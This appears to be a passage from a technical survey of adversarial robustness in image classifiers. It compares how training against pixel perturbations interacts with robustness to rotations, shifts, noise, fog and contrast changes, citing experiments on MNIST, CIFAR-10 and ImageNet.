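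### Ignoring changes that alter the label

A classifier can also be invariant to changes that ought to alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards. For an ImageNet photograph, the network outputs as many numbers as the photograph contains, but only 1,000 of them, the class scores, decide the label. They combined the class scores of one photograph with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network's 29.5% error on ImageNet was ordinary for its time, and a gradient search produced similar pictures for a standard ResNet. Neither network was trained specifically for robustness, so such training cannot be the only cause of excessive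 invariance.

Training or designing a classifier to be robust within a norm ball can make it more likely to ignore changes that alter an image's correct label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Since MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, the classifier withstands large ℓ∞ perturbations. But if the missing strokes of a 4 were drawn around a 1 in grey of value 0.49, the first step would turn them black and the classifier would still label the image "1".

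A classifier that ignores part of its input can make both kinds of error. In another of their examples, the task is to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures length from only 490 coordinates, yet is almost perfectly accurate on random test points. An attacker can move a point along the large sphere, shifting some of its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the small sphere. The attacker can also move a point from the small sphere to the large one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still assign it to the small sphere.

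Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) generalized such examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. A classifier that is robust only up to ε* may still fail on images further from x that have the same label, while one that is robust beyond ε* must mislabel the image at distance ε*. The row of pixels with one bright spot is an example, because any ball around it that contains the row with the spot shifted also contains the blank row.

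A distance measure would avoid the dilemma if it placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had it could correctly label every new image by keeping one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues use another artificial task to explain how a network can be robust beyond ε* and still score well on a test set. The true label is the sign of a feature that equals +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a tidied dataset the two agree 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on 95% of the dataset and withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.99, because they cannot change that feature's sign. However, a perturbation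 just over 0.5 can change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature in MNIST, where it is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8.

They also showed that a correct certificate can cover too wide a range and guarantee the original label for images that no longer match it. One MNIST network had a proven accuracy of 87% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits, and 40 people then labelled a mixture of edited and unedited digits. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new label. The network agreed with the human labels on only 12% of those digits.

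At this size of perturbation, the two kinds of robustness contradict each other. If the ball around an 8 contains a slightly tilted 3, a classifier must label that image "8" to be robust in the ball and "3" to be robust to rotation. This argument needs no assumptions about strong and weak features, but it needs a large ball. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust in balls of considerable size. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, can reliably mislead people. They expect the same trade-off on larger photographs once networks become robust enough, but they did not demonstrate it there.

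## Training for one kind of robustness and testing for the other

The theorems concern artificial data, so only experiments can show whether networks trained on real images face the same conflicts. Researchers usually train a network for one kind of robustness and compare it with an ordinary network on a test of the other kind. The two kinds of robustness are opposed if the specially trained network does worse, and independent if both networks do about equally well. These cases can be hard to tell apart because training for robustness usually also lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

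### ℓ∞ training and the grid search

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid of 775 rotations and shifts on networks with adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball.

| Accuracy | MNIST, standard | MNIST, ℓ∞ training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
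| Grid, both | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network was almost as accurate as the standard one on unchanged digits but failed on nearly all of them under the full grid of rotations and shifts. Shifts account for the difference, since the two networks were about equally robust to rotations alone. The two kinds of robustness therefore seem to conflict, at least for shifts.

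On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 12 points, which complicates the comparison with the standard network. Because the grid of rotations and shifts includes the unchanged picture, dividing accuracy under the grid by accuracy on unchanged pictures gives the share of initially correct images that stay correct. This share was 27% for the standard network and 26% for the ℓ∞-trained one under rotations alone, 71% and 74% under shifts alone, and 3% and 8% under both together. These differences are small next to the effect of training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts, which raised accuracy under the full grid to 69%. The two kinds of robustness therefore look independent on CIFAR-10.

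The small rise from 2.80% to 6.02% is not reliable on its own. In the separate experiment on filling the corners, ℓ∞ training lowered grid accuracy from 8.08% to 7.20% with black corners and raised it from 5.37% to 12.89% with mirrored corners. Tramèr and Boneh found a rise from 5.9% to about 9% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after training with half the usual ℓ∞ limit. In their MNIST experiment, ℓ∞ training could not lower accuracy under rotations and shifts, because the standard network already scored zero.

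The difference between the datasets may come from random crops, which shift the image. Standard CIFAR-10 training includes them, while the MNIST networks were trained only on centred digits. Without the crops, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under shifts fell from 66.17% to 46.07%. Perhaps ℓ∞ training reduces robustness to shifts only when nothing else in the training promotes that robustness, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

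Relying on the weaker gradient search for rotations and shifts would have led to the opposite conclusions about ℓ∞ training. Under that search, ℓ∞ training appeared to raise accuracy slightly on MNIST, from 79.84% to 81.23%, and to lower it sharply on CIFAR-10, from 62.69% to 33.24%. Under the grid search, it lowered accuracy sharply on MNIST and raised it slightly on CIFAR-10.

### Training against larger perturbations

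Kamath and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and MNIST networks with limits of up to 0.4, then measured their consistency under random rotations and shifts. As the limit grew, the networks became more robust to additive perturbations and less consistent under transformations. The same happened on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and the perturbed image.

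Consistency can fall without any loss of accuracy, however. Kamath and colleagues argue that consistency is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy when a network is highly accurate on unchanged images, and they report the same trend in both. But the accuracies they list for CIFAR-10 under random rotations of up to 180° hardly differ between ordinary and ℓ∞-trained networks:

| Network | Training | Unchanged | Randomly rotated |
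|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% |
| VGG16 | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| VGG16 | TRADES, limit 8/255 | 79.35% | 32.20% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 94.44% | 35.35% |
| ResNet18 | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | 83.72% | 33.50% |
| ResNet18 | TRADES, limit 8/255 | 81.83% | 32.96% |

Accuracy on rotated images fell by about 1 to 2.5 points, while accuracy on unchanged images fell by 11 to 14 points. The VGG16 network with ordinary adversarial training lost 0.92 points on rotated images, which is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. None of these networks had been trained on rotations, so all of them did badly on rotated images and their accuracy had little room to fall further. Even so, these results are weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are opposed.

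### Rotation training and ℓ∞ attacks

In the other direction, Kamath and colleagues trained networks on random rotations, with a maximum angle from 0° to 180°, and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations. The wider the range of training rotations, the more labels the attack changed. For a VGG16 network trained on the full range, perturbations of only 2/255 changed the labels of more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Training on wider shifts had a similar effect, as did training group-equivariant networks, which have quarter turns built into their design. The loss of robustness to perturbations therefore does not depend on how a network becomes robust to rotation.

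On MNIST, Kamath and colleagues report that accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.3 fell from around 65% without rotations in training to 20% with the full range. By their estimate, training with rotations also moved the boundary between classes closer to the images. The smallest ℓ2 change that flips an image's label shrank from an average of about 5 to below 4.

The starting figure of 65% is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training, since Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary MNIST network scored zero at a limit of 0.3. The most likely explanation is that Kamath and colleagues normalised the data, which usually stretches the pixel scale, so a change of 0.3 is smaller than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The fall from 65% to 20% is still informative because every network in the series presumably faced the same attack, but neither figure can be compared with results from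 other studies.

At 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG16 network had an accuracy of 0.05% under attack, and the one trained on all rotations had 0.00%. Rotation training therefore slightly reduced robustness to very small perturbations in networks that had almost no robustness to larger ones.

Adding rotations to adversarial training is a more demanding test, because adversarially trained networks have robustness that the rotations could reduce. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on unrotated images under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, for networks trained with and without random rotations of up to 180°. The last two columns give the ratio of this accuracy to accuracy on unchanged images.

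| Network and method | Under attack, no rotations | Under attack, with rotations | Share surviving, no rotations | Share surviving, with rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary adversarial training | 44.88% | 32.79% | 56% | 60% |
| ResNet18, ordinary adversarial training | 47.67% | 38.00% | 57% | 58% |
| VGG16, TRADES | 46.90% | 29.93% | 59% | 48% |
| ResNet18, TRADES | 50.92% | 36.13% | 62% | 53% |

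Training on rotated images lowered accuracy under attack by 10 to 17 points. With ordinary adversarial training, this accuracy fell in proportion to accuracy on unchanged images, which dropped from 80.08% to 54.60% for VGG16. These networks became worse at the task overall, as one might expect when a network of fixed size has to learn every object at every angle. Networks trained with TRADES also became more fragile, keeping a smaller share of their correct answers under attack.

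### Shift-invariant networks under attack

Singla and colleagues changed the network's design instead of training it on rotated images. Their best-controlled experiment used a network with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as wide as an MNIST image (28 pixels). Without padding, each filter fits over the image in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one. Padding the image by wrapping it around at its edges lets each filter fit in more positions, and the network averages the responses over all of them. More padding therefore makes the network more invariant to cyclic shifts without changing the size or number of its filters.

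Consistency under random shifts was 18% with no padding, 38% with 20 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. As consistency rose, accuracy under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks fell. This agrees with the paper's theorem on black and white dots. However, padding changes more than invariance, since each filter's response becomes an average over hundreds of positions. The experiment also covers only one very simple design on one easy dataset.

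Their comparisons of realistic networks are less controlled. On SVHN, ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks on unchanged images but less accurate under strong attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the most robust of the convolutional networks compared but had the lowest consistency, at 78.11%, while all the others exceeded 85%. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78.06% and 83.51%, withstood attacks better than two ResNets with consistencies of 87.23% and 88.31%.

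These networks differ in more than shift invariance. AlexNet, for instance, is an older design without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and has been blamed by other researchers for adversarial examples. Singla and colleagues found that VGG networks without batch normalisation were still much less robust than AlexNet, but they could not rule out every other difference. Their attacks also took only ten gradient steps from one starting point, which might overstate the robustness of some designs more than others.

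Invariance does not always reduce robustness to additive changes. When Zhang blurred the feature maps of a ResNet-50, the network became more consistent under shifts and made fewer errors on noisy photographs. This does not contradict the result from Singla and colleagues, because Zhang tested random noise and they tested adversarial perturbations. How a network achieves invariance probably matters too. A blur removes fine detail, where much of the noise lies, while averaging over positions keeps the fine detail but discards its location.

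### Noise training and changes in light

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) describes a dispute over whether robustness to additive perturbations helps with fog, brightness and contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that a form of adversarial training made networks more robust to the corruptions in a small version of ImageNet-C. Nic Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that the two kinds of robustness should rise together, but they had mixed results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and saw large losses on some corruptions. Also in 2019, Daniel Kang and colleagues reported that adversarial training helped against elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 classes of ImageNet.

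Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on all 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell slightly on elastic distortion and JPEG compression but severely on other corruptions. They concluded that robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply robustness to common corruptions.

Training on random noise worked much better. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise of carefully chosen strength to half of the images in each batch. This beat almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C. They report that the improvement extended to corruptions other than noise, so it did not come only from the similarity between the training noise and the test noise. Earlier attempts had done worse, perhaps because Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and added noise to every image, while another group used far stronger noise.

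Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, the generator, which learns the distribution that most often fools the classifier. The generator treats every pixel separately, so it controls how likely each size of change is but cannot produce a spatial pattern. The classifier and the generator train in alternation. To keep the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise, a fifth of the images in each batch receive noise from saved older versions of the generator. Training this way improved the ImageNet-C score further. Networks trained on random noise were also slightly more accurate under adversarial attack than an ordinary network.

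An average over the non-noise corruptions can still hide losses on a few of them. Dong Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), found that both noise training and adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast. They attributed the difference to frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow ones that vary gradually across the picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Fog and changes in brightness or contrast mostly affect the slow waves, while much of the energy in noise is in the fast ones.

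Protecting a network against noise could leave it vulnerable to fog. Suppose a detector averages 16 pixels, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. The noise in the average is 0.2/√16, or 0.05, but fog that adds 0.2 to every pixel also adds 0.2 to the average. If a detector instead takes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, the fog cancels out but the noise grows to 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. If noise training shifts a network from differences towards averages, the network will handle noise better and fog worse.

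Low contrast may also hurt adversarially trained networks by making edges too faint for them to rely on. The strongest contrast change in ImageNet-C multiplies differences between pixels by 0.05, so the difference across an edge between pixels of 0.25 and 0.75 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.025. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change the difference between two pixels by up to 0.063. Training against that attacker therefore discourages a network from using edges this faint.

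Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation by adding a single wave at a time to test pictures. Networks with noise training or adversarial training made fewer errors than ordinary ones on high-frequency waves and more errors on the lowest-frequency waves. The researchers then tried to reverse the effect by training a network on additive noise with the same mixture of frequencies as ImageNet-C's fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but did worse on the fog itself. Frequency therefore describes which corruptions networks handle worse after noise or adversarial training, but it does not reliably predict which training will help. Yin and colleagues suggest that low-frequency waves are harder for a network to ignore because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. Fog also washes out colours, an effect that added noise does not imitate.

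Hsiung and colleagues tested milder edits on ImageNet, and ℓ∞ training again made the network less robust to them. Under the worst brightness change, the standard network kept 91% of its accuracy on unchanged photographs, while the ℓ∞-trained network kept 86%. Under the worst contrast change, they kept 94% and 90%. The evidence that the two kinds of robustness conflict therefore holds up better after adjusting for clean accuracy when the changes are photometric than when they are rotations of CIFAR-10 images.

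### Training on both kinds of change

A network can also be trained for both kinds of robustness from the start. Tramèr and Boneh found a damaging ℓ∞ perturbation and a damaging rotation and shift for each training image. One of their methods trains on whichever raises the loss more, and the other trains on both. They tested each network on 1,000 images and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both attacks.

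For comparison, they trained a separate network against each attack. If those networks are as good as possible, the lower of their two scores is an upper limit on any single network's score against both attacks. A network would reach that limit only if every image it misclassified under the easier attack was also misclassified under the harder one. The table gives the results for rotations and shifts and, on CIFAR-10, for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norm balls.

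| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling from separate networks | Trained on the worse change | Trained on both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% |

Joint training fell 5 to 9 points short of the ceiling, and Tramèr and Boneh put the usual loss from training for robustness to several attacks at 5 to 10 points. On CIFAR-10, models trained on both ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations lost about as much as models trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, so the conflict between additive and spatial robustness was no worse than that between two norm balls.

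The trade-off was also far milder than the theorem's artificial data would suggest. On those data, no single classifier could average much below 42.5% error across the two attacks, but the best jointly trained networks averaged 12.4% on MNIST and 27.0% on CIFAR-10. Real images evidently contain features that withstand both attacks.

The two attacks mostly defeated the same images. The MNIST network trained on the worse of the two changes was 89.6% accurate under ℓ∞ attack and 85.6% accurate under rotations and shifts. If failures under the two attacks had been unrelated, the network would have classified about 76.7% of images correctly under both, but it did so for 83.8%. Some images seem easy to classify robustly whatever the attack.

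On CIFAR-10, the joint networks labelled every training image correctly under attack but made errors on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise the training images because they fail to find features robust to both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the robustness lost through joint training, though Tramèr and Boneh did not test this.

### Rotation and noise in the same picture

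Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst ℓ∞ perturbation on top of rotations and shifts, and found that the accuracy losses were roughly additive. Suppose noise alone causes 20% of images to be misclassified and rotation alone 30%. If every image misclassified under noise were also misclassified under rotation, the combined loss would be 30 points. If the errors were unrelated, the loss would be 44 points, since 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.56. An additive loss of 50 points means either that the two changes cause errors on different images or that the combination causes errors on some images that are classified correctly under each change alone. They took the roughly additive losses as further evidence that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

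The earlier attacker could use the full range of both changes, but Tramèr and Boneh tested the attacker from their theorem on mixing, who has to divide one budget between moving the image and perturbing its pixels. With an even split, this attacker can rotate the image by up to 15°, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 2/255. The attack tries many random rotations and shifts, searches for the best perturbation for each, and keeps the most damaging result.

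| Networks trained on the worse change | Attacker picks one kind | Attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Combining two kinds of change reduced accuracy much more when one of them was spatial, which is consistent with the theorem on linear classifiers. The attack samples rotations at random instead of trying a full grid, so the true worst-case accuracy may be even lower. Each network was trained on only one kind of change, so training on mixtures might recover some of the lost accuracy. A tilted, noisy camera produces such mixtures, but its noise is random and therefore less harmful than noise chosen by an attack.

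### Raising the difficulty step by step

Kamath and colleagues found that the simplest way to combine the two kinds of training, doing one after the other, fails. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and then on rotations lost all its adversarial robustness. In the reverse order, it lost its robustness to rotation. They instead proposed a curriculum in which every training image is rotated at random and then attacked. Over three stages, the range of rotations grows from ±120° to ±150° to ±180°, and the ℓ∞ limit from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255.

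| Training of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Unchanged | Random rotation to 180° | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| ℓ∞ only | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| ℓ∞, then rotations | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
| Rotations, then ℓ∞ | 81.03% | 33.19% | 45.80% |
| Both at full strength | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Curriculum | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

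The curriculum beat training at full strength on all three measures. Kamath and colleagues also tried gradually increasing only one of the two difficulties. Starting with small perturbations but the full range of rotations gave 62.17% accuracy on unchanged images and 33.63% under attack. Starting with a narrower range of rotations but full-strength perturbations gave 58.08% on unchanged images and 35.57% under attack. Starting with small perturbations thus explains most of the gain on unchanged images, while starting with narrower rotations explains more of the gain under attack.

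Kamath and colleagues report a smaller advantage for a larger network, ResNet18. The curriculum raised its accuracy under attack only from 38.00% to 38.84%, although its accuracy on rotated images rose from 64.53% to 68.67%. Most of the conflict between the two kinds of robustness also remained. Compared with VGG16 networks trained for only one kind, the curriculum network was 9 points worse under attack and 22 points worse on rotated images. Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks lost much less, but the rotations in their experiments only went up to 30°.

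In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Ke Sun, Mingjie Li and Zhouchen Lin looked for the whole range of compromises between three goals: ordinary accuracy, robustness to additive perturbations and spatial robustness. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network improves on it in one goal without doing worse in another. Their method adjusts the weight of each goal in the training loss to find such networks. This makes the trade-offs explicit but does not remove them, so a user still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

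### Perceptual distance and unforeseen attacks

Joint training covers only the changes that its designers thought of. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi tried to cover many kinds at once in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by replacing the norm ball with a ball in a distance that imitates human perception:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a long list of a trained network's internal responses to x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Two pictures are close if they produce similar responses, even when their pixels differ. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers against the worst image within a fixed distance of each training image. They then tested them with five attacks not used in training, including one that shifts each pixel by its own small amount and one that changes colours. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly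 under all five attacks, and they report more than twice the accuracy of the next best network.

This is the most direct evidence that one kind of training can give robustness to additive, spatial and colour changes together, but it applies only to changes that people hardly notice. The distance compares responses at matching positions, so a 30° rotation, which moves most of the content, probably lies far outside the ball. A ball large enough to include such rotations might also contain pictures of other things, which is the same difficulty as with norm balls.

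Other researchers have built tests from attacks that a network's designers are unlikely to have trained on. Kang and colleagues introduced this approach in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), with attacks such as adding snow or fog in a pattern the attacker chooses. A later version has eighteen attacks that do not fit in norm balls, and its results show that existing measures of robustness do not capture how well networks withstand them. High accuracy in an ℓ∞ ball is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a new kind of change.

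### Unequal tests

All of these comparisons depend on the limits the researchers chose. Degrees of rotation and steps of brightness have no common scale, so a rotation of 30° may be a much harder or much easier test than an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255. In a 2019 study of how robustness transfers between attacks, Kang and colleagues found that the results could change with the size of the perturbation, and they recommended testing a wide range of sizes. Kamath and colleagues varied the sizes, whereas Engstrom and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh used one range of rotations and shifts for most of their tests.

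Random and worst-case tests can also show opposite effects. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy from 60.93% to 58.33% under a single random rotation and shift, but raised it under the grid search. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy in both tests, by six points in the random test and 25 in the grid search. Kamath and colleagues compared random rotations with worst-case perturbations, so their results provide little evidence about the worst rotation.

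Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on unchanged images adjusts for differences in baseline accuracy, but it can end up comparing networks on images of different difficulty. The VGG16 network trained on rotations and perturbations at full strength kept 60% of its correct answers under attack, more than the network trained on perturbations alone. But it classified only 54.60% of unchanged images correctly, and these were probably the easiest ones, on which any network would be more robust. A fairer comparison would use only the images that both networks label correctly when unchanged, which requires results for each image, not just averages.

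Most of the evidence on rotations comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where images are at most 32 pixels wide. Engstrom and colleagues list no ℓ∞-trained network for ImageNet, and the largest images in Kamath and colleagues' series are 64 pixels wide. Size may matter. Kang and colleagues saw a gain under elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 classes of ImageNet, but Rusak and colleagues saw a slight loss when they tested a different network on all 1,000. The networks in these joint-training experiments are also small by the standards of 2026, and each learned only from its experiment's dataset. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied photographs might already have features that withstand both kinds of change, so training it for both could involve a smaller trade-off.
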